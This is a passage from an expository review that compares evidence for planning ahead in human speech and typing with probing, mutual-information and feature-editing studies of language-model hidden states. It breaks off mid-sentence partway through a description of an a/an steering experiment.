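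The researchers grouped speech sounds by how the mouth makes them. For example, "p" and "b" both require closed lips. In the half second before a word, the activity of 127 neurons varied with the sounds in that word. Decoders that used all the neurons could tell whether the coming word contained a given type of sound, with an average AUC of 0.75. Their accuracy peaked 405 milliseconds before the word for prefixes and suffixes, 195 milliseconds before it for individual sounds, and 70 milliseconds before it for syllables.

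Decoders trained on brain activity from before a word also worked while the person was saying it, with an AUC of 0.76 for sounds. Azizpour and colleagues had looked for a similar match in listeners and found only a brief one. But most of the activity changed when speech began. The five patterns that captured 98.4% of its variation before a word captured only 11.9% during the word.

Khanna and colleagues also checked whether the neurons were just responding to speech the participants had heard. When three participants listened to words, 37 of their 126 neurons responded selectively to the sounds, but only 10 of those 37 also responded selectively when the person was preparing to speak. The activity before speech is therefore unlikely to be a lingering response to the speaker's own voice.

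It is harder to rule out that the decoders picked up activity left over from saying the previous word. The AUC was still 0.72 when the researchers left out words whose predecessor contained the sound they were decoding, but a different sound in the previous word can also be a clue. In these sentences, "was" often comes before "chasing" or "being", so a decoder could use activity left over from "was" to guess that a suffix is coming. That might be why the decoders detected suffixes so early. The researchers also split the words into training and test sets at random, so words from the same sentence could end up in both.

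### Speakers and listeners in conversation

In two ECoG studies, people spoke freely. *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts* (Zada, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients talking face to face and used GPT-2 embeddings to predict the activity in both brains. Predictions of the speaker's activity were most accurate about 250 milliseconds before a word began, and predictions of the listener's activity were most accurate about 250 milliseconds after it began. A regression fitted to the speaker's activity before a word also predicted the listener's activity after it.

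The other study, *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), followed four patients around the clock during their hospital stays. It covers about 100 hours of conversation, in which the patients spoke 230,238 words and heard 289,971. The embeddings came from Whisper, an OpenAI program that transcribes speech. "Speech embeddings" came from the part of Whisper that processes sound, and "language embeddings" came from the part that writes the transcript.

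When patients spoke, language embeddings best predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus 505 milliseconds before a word began, and speech embeddings best predicted activity in motor and touch areas 200 milliseconds before it. When they listened, speech embeddings came first, best predicting activity in the superior temporal gyrus 54 milliseconds after the word began, followed by language embeddings in the inferior frontal gyrus at 247 milliseconds. The average word lasted 227 milliseconds, so 505 milliseconds is about the length of two words.

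Comparing speakers with listeners is more informative than looking at the speakers' scores alone. Traces of earlier words can make the score positive before a word begins, but they wouldn't normally make it peak before the word. Contextual embeddings could shift the peak earlier because they also describe the preceding words, but they should shift it for listeners too. The early peak in speakers is therefore good evidence that the signal includes preparation.

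Brain activity before speech is weaker evidence of how far ahead people prepare words than of whether they prepare them at all. Suppose a speaker prepares each word only 250 milliseconds before saying it. An analyst could use the speaker's brain activity while preparing "Sherlock" to help predict "Holmes", even if the speaker had not begun preparing "Holmes". Correlations between neighbouring words can therefore make people seem to plan further ahead than they do.

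In a finer analysis, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) divided the speech following each word's onset into 20-millisecond segments. When patients listened, later segments matched later brain activity, but when they spoke, all the segments matched activity about 300 milliseconds before the word began. The researchers conclude that the brain has the whole word's sequence of movements ready by then. But the segments together covered 400 milliseconds, and half of all words lasted less than 189, so many of the later segments may belong to the next word. Those later segments could match early activity because people prepare two words together, or because Whisper's embeddings of neighbouring segments share information.

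*Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* reports fMRI evidence that when people speak spontaneously, they build the grammatical structure of a phrase mostly before each word, but when they listen, they fit each word into the structure as it arrives. The amount of structure speakers had to build in advance also predicted how long they paused before a word. This second result is useful because it doesn't depend on brain recordings, though it concerns grammar and not which word comes next.

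The brain might represent the words a speaker plans and the words a listener expects in the same way. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 pairs of people with fMRI as they discussed suggested topics. They fitted one regression with the same weights for speaking and listening, and another with separate weights. Across 11 brain regions, they attributed 80% of the fit to what the two activities shared. But speakers also hear and understand themselves, and fMRI is too slow to separate this comprehension from preparing to speak. The shared part may therefore reflect comprehension during both speaking and listening.

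### Typing memorised sentences

Speaking moves facial muscles, which disturbs EEG and MEG recordings. To avoid this, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 skilled typists in *From Thought to Action*. The experimenters chose each Spanish sentence. The typists read it one word at a time, held it in mind for a second and a half, and typed it without seeing the letters on the screen.

The researchers decoded four descriptions of what people were typing: a GPT-2 embedding of the sentence up to and including the current word, a static embedding of the word, an embedding of the syllable, and the letter. Using MEG, they could decode a word from 1.5 seconds before its first keystroke, or almost two words ahead at the typists' pace, its first syllable from 520 milliseconds before, and its first letter from 220 milliseconds before. Overall, information about context rose first, followed by information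 about the word, syllable and letter. After the word, information about letters faded first and information about context faded last.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the brain breaking a sentence down into smaller and smaller units until it reaches the individual keystrokes. That is a plausible account of typing, but correlations between neighbours could produce the same order. Suppose that brain activity reflects only what the person is typing now, with a score of 0.2 for each description. With invented correlations, the scores one step earlier would be:

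| Description | Correlation between neighbours | Score one step earlier | Approximate length of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.8 | 0.16 | 800 milliseconds |
| Word | 0.3 | 0.06 | 800 milliseconds |
| Letter | 0.1 | 0.02 | Less than 200 milliseconds |

The contexts of neighbouring words are very similar because each one includes all the earlier words. Context would therefore be the easiest to decode before a word is produced, and letters the hardest, even if the brain did not plan ahead. The same correlations exist after the word, so they could also explain why the decoding of letters faded first.

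Zhang and colleagues tested their decoders on sentences that were not in the training data, which stops a decoder from recognising a sentence it has already seen. But every sentence had a subject, a verb and an object, so the typist's position in the sentence was still a clue to the next word. The typists had also memorised the whole sentence, so a decoder might detect a word that they remembered but had not yet begun preparing to type.

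The code for each item kept changing, as it does in listeners. The researchers could decode words for 2.8 seconds in all, but a decoder fitted at the moment typing began worked for only about 360 milliseconds. They could also decode up to five successive letters from a single moment. They explain the changing code the same way Gwilliams and colleagues did for listeners.

### Why producing a word doesn't settle the matter

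None of these studies reports a passive control like the one Schönmann and colleagues used for listening. When someone says "Sherlock Holmes", their brain moves the mouth to say "Sherlock", hears the word and remembers it. A regression could predict "Holmes" from the brain activity involved in any of these. The speaker is also preparing to say "Holmes", but the regression can succeed without detecting that preparation.

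One control would be to test whether the coming word's embedding also predicts the speaker's earlier sound, or a typist's earlier keystrokes. The result would be harder to interpret than with listeners, because a speaker's brain helps produce the sound. Someone about to say "umbrella" first says "an", so the sound already reflects the planned word. If the embedding predicted brain activity no better than it predicted the sound, the result would be inconclusive, because the plan might have influenced both.

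A better approach is to use words without these correlations. Krasa and colleagues did this with two people who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Both had electrodes implanted in the brain for a trial of a speech device. They heard nonsense words such as "kahnahsh", waited, and then tried to say them. The words used every possible combination of a few consonants, so knowing the first consonant did not help predict the third.

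During the wait, the researchers could decode all three consonants from parts of premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. They then asked one participant to say "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in every possible order, with repeats. Before speech began, the AUC in the best area was 0.75 for the first word, 0.55 for the second and 0.48 for the third, and only the first was significantly above chance. The signal might have been a memory of the sound, since the participant had just heard all three words, but a simple memory trace should also have contained the last and most recent word.

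Word boundaries also mattered when the sounds were the same. The researchers presented four syllables either as one word or as two two-syllable words. The last two syllables were harder to decode in advance when they formed a separate word. The AUC was 0.665 when they were part of the longer word and 0.09 lower when they were separate. This suggests that premotor cortex prepares speech roughly one word at a time. ALS may have reduced how far ahead it prepares, because people with the disease often pause between words. Other brain areas may plan further ahead. Krasa and colleagues cite evidence that people take about 10 milliseconds longer to start speaking for each extra word.

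Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding words during sentence production*, used a different way to keep neighbouring words out of the training data. Ten patients with ECoG electrodes named pictures of six characters, including Dracula and Frankenstein, one at a time. The researchers trained classifiers on these recordings, so the classifiers couldn't learn which words usually come before "Dracula". They then tested the classifiers on recordings made while the patients described scenes in full sentences.

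In active sentences such as "Dracula is hitting Frankenstein", the classifiers mostly detected each name as the patient said it. In passive sentences such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", they detected both names throughout, so "Dracula" was detectable several words early. But the classifiers may have picked up thoughts about a character as well as preparation to say the name. The patients could see both characters whichever kind of sentence they used, so seeing the picture can't fully explain the difference. Passive sentences are harder, though, and might make people keep both characters in mind. The first name also stayed detectable after the patient had said it, so the signal was not specific to upcoming words.

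### Interrupting and stimulating speech

Researchers could measure how far ahead a speaker commits to a word, even without a brain recording, by changing what the speaker needs to say partway through a sentence. Suppose someone is describing a picture with "The mouse was being chased by the cat", and the cat turns into a dog before they reach the last word. They will say "dog" if the change comes early enough, but if it comes too late they will say "cat" and perhaps correct themselves. Researchers could vary the moment of the change to find the latest point at which the speaker can still switch words.

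With recordings of brain activity, researchers could compare sentences in which the picture changed at the same moment but the speaker said "cat" in some and "dog" in others. Because the preceding words would be identical, traces of them could not explain a difference in activity. The difference could still come from how quickly the speaker noticed the dog, which would affect both the activity and the choice of word.

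Electrical stimulation would test causation more directly. Surgeons already stimulate the cortex of awake patients to find areas where stimulation stops speech. Krasa and colleagues note that animal experiments have causally linked preparatory activity to the movement that follows. Researchers could briefly stimulate the inferior frontal gyrus half a second before a particular word. If activity there helps prepare that word, the speaker should say the preceding words normally but delay that word or get it wrong. Stimulation at other moments should not have the same effect on that word.

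This would show that the area is needed at that moment, but not that it represents the particular word, because the current disrupts everything the area is doing. To show that the activity is a plan for "umbrella", researchers would have to replace it with the activity for "coat" and see whether the speaker says "a coat" instead of "an umbrella". Electrodes can't do that in a person, but experimenters can attempt the equivalent in a language model.

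## Decoding future words from a language model's hidden states

A language model is much easier to record than a brain, because researchers can read every hidden state in full, without noise, and rerun the same text as often as they like. To look for upcoming words, they usually train a probe to predict a later token from an earlier hidden state, much as others decode a word from brain activity before its onset. In both cases, decoding might succeed only because the recording contains traces of earlier words that help predict the later one, but researchers can state this concern exactly for a model.

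### The text sets the limit

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing, A, reduces uncertainty about another, B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log₂ [ p(*a*, *b*) / ( p(*a*) p(*b*) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. Let P be the prefix (the text so far), H the hidden state the model computes from it, and F a later word. Anyone who has the prefix and the model can compute the hidden state, so being told the hidden state as well adds nothing to what they can learn about the later word. Therefore

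I(H; F) ≤ I(P; F)

By the data-processing inequality, a good enough predictor could predict from the text anything that a probe can predict from a hidden state.

A language model's hidden state depends only on the text and the model's weights, which are the same for every text. A speaker's brain can also hold an intention that isn't in the words spoken so far.

A successful linear probe shows that information about the future is easy to read out. Suppose a text describes two coin tosses and later contains the word "same" if they match and "different" if they don't. The two tosses determine the later word, but a linear regression that receives them as separate numbers does no better than chance, because neither toss alone is related to the answer. If the model computes whether they match and stores the result in its hidden state, a linear probe can read it, even though the result adds no information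 beyond the tosses themselves.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As the model counted in writing, they used a probe to try to predict its final answer from its hidden states. The prompt determines the correct answer before the counting starts, but for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the probe gave that answer a probability of only 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.94 after the last.

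Information can also become harder to decode from hidden states as the text gets longer. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes to predict the final rhyming word. The probes did much better at the line break before the second line than at tokens within that line. The text up to those later tokens includes everything up to the line break, so the probes can't have done worse because the text contained less information about the rhyme.

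### When the sampler decides

Running a model twice on the same prefix produces the same hidden state, apart from tiny rounding errors. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. Sampling will produce "cat" about 60% of the time, but a probe can't determine from the hidden state which word will be sampled in a given run, because that state is the same either way. The best possible probe would assign the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

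The hidden state can therefore encode that "cat" is more likely than "dog", but not which word will be sampled. If a person completed the same sentence many times, their brain activity before "cat" might differ from their activity before "dog". In a model, the hidden states before the two words can differ only after the sampler has picked a token that favours one animal, because that token is then part of the prefix.

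Many studies avoid the randomness of sampling by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The prefix then determines the whole continuation, so a probe could in principle predict tokens perfectly at any distance. Results from these studies may overstate how well a probe could predict the output of a chatbot that samples its words.

### Tokens a few places ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how far ahead they could decode tokens from a single hidden state, up to a limit of four. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City", so they tested whether the hidden state at "in" reveals "York" and "City" as well as "New".

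The best method copied the hidden state into another run of GPT-J, after a short artificial prompt trained to bring out the later tokens. For the token after the next one, this method was right about 48% of the time. Predictions based on how often one token follows another were right 20.1% of the time. A linear probe at a middle layer was right about a quarter of the time, so most of the advantage over these token-pair statistics depended on using GPT-J to read the state.

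According to the equations, the researchers also gave GPT-J the tokens in between, so it had already received "New" when it had to predict "York". A language model can often make that prediction without a copied hidden state. A useful control would be to copy in a hidden state from an unrelated text and measure how far accuracy falls.

Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy for the token after that was 26% where GPT-J's confidence in the next token was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in the brain, and the passive explanation for it applies here too. A plain record of the last ten words might also predict later tokens better than word pairs do.

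Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three larger models and found that, in ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. Ma and Rui trained on just 1,000 texts, so more data might reveal a weak signal. Xu and colleagues found a similar decline when a model with 7 billion parameters reasoned in writing. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time. Accuracy held up further ahead only in tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern, which also makes later tokens easier to guess from the text alone.

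The couplets were an exception. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes predicted it far better than they predicted a token eight places ahead in ordinary text. But if the first line ends in "fright", a probe can learn to guess "night" from a hidden state that records only "fright". Ma and Rui call this possibility "passive attention accumulation", and because of it they went on to change the hidden states.

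### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They took hidden states from the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict properties of the response. Their main tests covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The probes predicted six properties:

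- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that would appear in a story
- the multiple-choice answer the model would give after an explanation
- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes beat random guessing on all six, and they still worked on prompts from a different collection. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

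Random guessing is a weak baseline because the prompts contain clues about the response. A request to explain why oceans matter will get a longer answer than a request for a capital city. Maths problems with more quantities tend to need more steps, a story that opens by a pond is more likely to mention a frog, and harder questions get more wrong answers. A regression on the words of the prompt might predict much of this without using the model's hidden states.

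Dong and colleagues found that, for several properties, the probes did poorly in the model's early layers and better in later ones. They take this as a sign of learned computation rather than simple correlations. But chat prompts usually end with the same few formatting tokens, and in the early layers the hidden state at those tokens has gathered little from the rest of the prompt. The poor early scores are therefore little evidence of how well the properties could be predicted from the whole prompt.

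The researchers also found that probes predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. They interpret this as a sign that models have plans they can't report. But they had fitted the probes to many of the models' actual response lengths, while the models got a few examples at most. A person who studied the same prompts and lengths would have a similar advantage over the models.

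For two of the properties, probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model makes a rough plan, attends to local details, and then returns to the plan. But they fitted the probes at the end of the prompt and applied them throughout the response. This is a form of temporal generalisation, so the dip could also mean that the information was still present but encoded differently.

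Xu and colleagues found that when a model had to count digits, probes could predict at the outset how long its reasoning would be. Longer inputs take longer to count, so the length of the input in the prompt is enough to explain this prediction. In another task, the model had to say whether two points in a network were connected. The length of its reasoning then depended on the path between the points, not on the length of the input, and the probes predicted it poorly.

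Xu and colleagues also tested early predictions of the final answer. On general-knowledge questions, these predictions beat chance but were right less often than the model was when it answered immediately without reasoning. The researchers conclude that the early states contain a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan worked out in advance.

### Measuring dependence without a trained predictor

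A flexible probe may learn relations that the model does not use. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by estimating mutual information directly. They trained small GPT-style models and compressed all the hidden states of a prefix, except those from the last layer, into one of 256 codes, and each later last-layer state into one of 64 codes. The compressors learned only to reconstruct the states, not to predict later ones. The researchers then calculated mutual information from how often each pair of codes occurred together.

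For sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its value for the next token. In a path-finding task, the model received a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. Here the mutual information stayed high along the whole route. On short routes with two intermediate points, the prefix was more informative about the second of these than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

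Counting codes rules out a probe as the source of the answer, but the answer could still come from the text. In the short puzzles, the goal connects to exactly two points, one on each correct route, while the start connects to at least four. An intermediate point can have any of 26 labels, so the initial uncertainty about each point is log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Looking up the goal's two neighbours reduces the uncertainty about the second point to 1 bit, while looking up the start's neighbours leaves at least 2 bits for the first. A model that only recorded these connections would therefore have about 3.7 bits of information about the second point and no more than 2.7 about the first, without having found a route. The researchers mention lower uncertainty as part of the explanation.

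The same argument applies to their evidence that models consider alternatives. Each puzzle had two correct routes and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. When a model wrote one correct route, the prefix codes shared more information with the other correct route than with a decoy. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones. But the goal's neighbours lie on the correct routes and on none of the decoys, so codes that recorded those neighbours would also share more information with the unused correct route. Putting static embeddings of the same list through the same compressor would test this directly.

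### Better predictions as the context grows

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that models plan poorly after a prompt written by a person and better as their own text accumulates. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of 60 random British adults, using greedy decoding. Each model produced 69 lists with different starting numbers. At each comma, the researchers used a regression to predict the number eight tokens later, the third guess after that comma, from the hidden state.

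The share of variance explained (R²) rose along the list to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model settles on a plan and keeps to it.

A simpler possibility is that the lists became repetitive, which often happens with greedy decoding. If a model keeps repeating "178, 165, 172", the third guess ahead is always the same as the current one, so any record of the current number predicts it perfectly. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses to limit links between them, but a model may not follow that instruction. A regression on the previous numbers alone would show how much of the rise comes from the text.

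The regression also had 4,096 inputs for Llama and 3,584 for Qwen, but only 69 examples at each position. As described, R² measures how well the regression fitted those same examples, so the result needs a test on held-out lists.

Their explanation would be easy to test further. If a model plans better because the text is its own, Llama's hidden states should predict the rest of a list less well when Qwen wrote the list than when Llama did. The two sets of lists would have to be equally repetitive.

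### Baselines that contain the text but no plan

Schönmann and colleagues compared the brain with signals that carry a story but can't predict it. Researchers can do the same for a language model at little cost, since they already have the text and the network:

| Baseline | What the probe receives | What an equally good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Word-pair statistics | The last token only | Common phrases explain the result |
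| Static embeddings of the prefix | The lists for the preceding tokens, in order | The words explain it without any computation by the model |
| Untrained network | Hidden states from the same network with random weights | Mixing words and positions is enough |
| Control task | The real hidden states, with random labels to predict | The probe can memorise its answers |
| Someone else's text | Hidden states from text the model read, with that writer's next words to predict | The result doesn't depend on the model having chosen the words |

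Static embeddings are the closest match to Schönmann and colleagues' word vectors. For properties of a whole response, such as its length, the baseline should cover the entire prompt, because a clue can appear anywhere in it. The baseline probe should be the same size as the hidden-state probe and use the same training examples, with whole documents held out for testing.

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about which words follow which, so it can't be planning. It is a useful addition because its hidden states still mix information from many tokens, as those of untrained GPT-2 XL did in Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis.

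If the trained model beats both, training has made information about the future easier to decode, but that information still may not be a plan. If a model's hidden states encode that a text is a recipe, a probe can predict "oven" from them even if they don't encode a choice of that word.

Ma and Rui point out that a flexible probe can also score well by memorising labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. Researchers give every word a random label, perhaps 3 for "cat" and 1 for "river", and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If the probes get 70% on the real task and 65% on the random one, the difference of 5 points, called selectivity, is a fairer measure of what the hidden states contribute. But a probe with high selectivity can still learn that "Holmes" follows "Sherlock",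 so control tasks don't replace the passive baselines.

Comparisons with text by another writer are the hardest to interpret. A model's hidden states depend only on the prefix, so they are the same whether the model is writing a text or reading it back later. Researchers can instead take one prefix with two continuations, one by the model and one by a person, and test how well probes predict each. Probes will usually predict the model's own words better because the model gives them higher probabilities, so a fair comparison uses words to which the model gave similar probabilities.

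### Readers that answer in words

A probe tests for one kind of information, chosen in advance. Newer methods use a second language model, or another copy of the first, to turn hidden states into sentences. These sentences can reveal information that nobody thought to test for, but the model that writes them can also predict upcoming words itself instead of decoding them from the hidden states.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover whole paragraphs. They had Llama-3.2-3B write texts and saved its hidden states from all layers at the break between two paragraphs. One method copied these states into a new run of Llama with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. The other used a linear regression to predict an embedding of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned into text. The researchers then used embeddings to compare each result with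 the paragraph Llama had originally written:

| Source of the paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama with a blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Llama with the copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| Llama with the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Regression and decoder | 0.55 |
| Llama with all the preceding text | 0.82 |

By this measure, the hidden states were about as informative as five tokens of the coming paragraph. The regression was better at recovering the general subject. Its paragraphs were at least in a related field 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the copied states. The copied states were better at recovering details. Their paragraphs shared some supporting facts with the original 15% of the time, compared with 3% for the regression.

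The blank prompt is too weak a baseline, because it contains nothing about the document. Nearly all the paragraphs in an article on the ancient Maya will be about the Maya or something related. A better baseline would be the paragraph before the break, or the prompt that asked for the article. Llama did much better with the preceding text than either method did with the hidden states.

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about later content. By that definition, the narrator's voice in Schönmann and colleagues' study would contain a plan, because it also carries information about the next word. Pochinkov and colleagues recognise that a complex probe could lead researchers to infer a plan that isn't there.

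They also tested when the next topic can be decoded, using Gemma-2-9B and texts that switched between two assigned topics. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model focuses on the current paragraph. Because the prompt had already given the second topic, the rise at the break shows that the topic became easier to decode, but not necessarily that the model chose what to write at that moment.

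Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer any question about another model's hidden states. The reader's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the researchers add the other model's hidden state *v* to the reader's own state *h*, after scaling *v* to the same length:

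*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The training set had about a million examples. In one task, the reader had to predict 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after the hidden states.

A reader trained to predict upcoming words from a hidden state can succeed by finding those words in the state. It can do equally well by recovering the earlier text from the state and continuing it, which any language model can do. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and says it makes such readers hard to evaluate. The paper also criticizes the token-prediction task and recommends training on text that the model under study wrote. That seems sensible for studying plans, because a reader trained on web text learns how other writers continued their documents, which may differ from what the model would have written.

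### Testing what a reader adds to the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether readers reveal anything that isn't already in the input. They tested a method that copies a hidden state into another run without training, and a trained reader of the kind that activation oracles build on. The questions covered six sorts of facts, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no hidden states:

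| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copied hidden state | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Trained reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither reader was more accurate than a baseline that used only the text. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that a reader has extracted anything beyond the input text.

Next, Li and colleagues tested text inversion directly. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from the hidden states, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. Its accuracy also averaged 0.64 across the six question sets. The hidden states contained enough of the text for a reader to succeed by recovering it, though this doesn't prove that the trained reader did so. Reconstruction from a single hidden state, instead of one for every token, did clearly worse than the copying method on three of the six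 sets.

A further experiment gave readers information that the model under study lacked, and the readers often used it in their answers. For example, a reader that has been given Alice's home country may name it even when the model under study lacks that information. A reader could likewise report that a model is about to write "Holmes" when only the reader predicts that word.

Karvonen and colleagues found better evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The prompts didn't mention the word, and the reader had not been trained on hidden states from any of these versions. The reader named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals.

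This result doesn't conflict with the limit set by the text, which applies to a single model. When the models differ, their weights also carry information. With M for the choice of model, the limit becomes

I(H; F) ≤ I(P, M; F)

where F can be any fact the reader has to report, such as the secret word. In another of the tests, the secret was an instruction hidden in the prompt in encoded form, so a text-only reader that could decode it might have found it too. There the reader's advantage was smaller, 59% against 52%.

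The researchers trained the models never to say the secret word, so its presence in the hidden states isn't a plan to write it. But a similar design could test for plans. Researchers could train two copies of a model to continue the same opening differently, so that one later introduces a dog and the other a cat. They would then give a reader the hidden states from both copies at the same point in the same text. Because the text is identical, the reader couldn't tell the copies apart by recovering it or by guessing how such stories usually go. If it named the right animal for each copy, the information must have come from the hidden states. Those states might still contain only a general leaning towards dogs or cats that plays no part in choosing the later word. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the states and check whether the later word changes.

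## Changing a supposed plan and watching the output

Experimenters can test whether a model's hidden state helps to cause a later word by editing that state, or one feature within it, and letting the model continue. The text up to that point is the same with and without the edit, so traces of earlier words can't explain a difference in what comes next. Most brain studies of listening have no such test.

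In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use "forward planning" for a representation that causes a particular later word, and "backward planning" for one that also shapes the words leading up to it. They count a representation as a plan only if it does both. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't shape the word leading up to "Austin".

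### Rabbit, habit and green

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

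The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they used a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of Haiku's layers using 30 million simpler features. Few of these features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. Features for words with the sound of "it" became active at that word. They activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, and the "rabbit" features later promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line.

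This trace describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by editing Haiku itself:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, "green" became a likely last word. The same edit at any other token had no effect.
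- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

In the trace, the "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons, which may explain why Haiku had written "like". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is especially informative because both words rhyme with "grab it". An edit that altered only Haiku's representation of the required rhyme sound would not favor one word over the other.

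The 70% figure shows only that Haiku can use a planned word when experimenters supply one. Suppressing features that arose on their own supports a stronger conclusion, that Haiku was already using them. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

A line can also end with the right word without leading up to it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does lead up to the word. But another published success, about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green", does not. A third, with "rabbit" injected, ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represented the animal rather than the word.

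### "A" or "an" before a planned noun

Tests of the choice between "a" and "an" gave unclear results with human readers, but in a model, experimenters can alter the expected noun directly. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

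The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the middle two fell in between. The smaller models' mistakes don't necessarily mean they can't find the right word. In a similar task about animals, models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

A model might correctly write "an" without planning ahead, if it has learned to do so after "financial records" without representing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen therefore looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. A feature qualified if it directly promoted the noun or its beginning, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" where they had been right. Multiplying them by five made models much more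 likely to choose "an" where they had been wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither edit made much difference when the right article was "a", which is the more common choice anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen ran two checks on this result. First, they multiplied randomly chosen features by five, which did not improve the models' choices. Second, they considered that the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly if the numbers the two add to the hidden state happen to be alike. To test this, they boosted the noun features again while holding all other features fixed, so that any effect had to be direct. The effect was much weaker and harmed the models' choices as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must have passed through other features, such as those that promote an article.

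A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would make the experiment a poor test of planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar features in the task about animals, where the model had to choose "is" before "1", and that a model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word. The reply is good, but in both tasks the plan reaches only one word past the word being chosen.

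Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler edit, which needs no transcoder, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected questions with answers such as "an elephant" and others with answers such as "a whale". At one layer and one token near the end of the question, they averaged the hidden states for each group. They then changed a new question's hidden state *h* to

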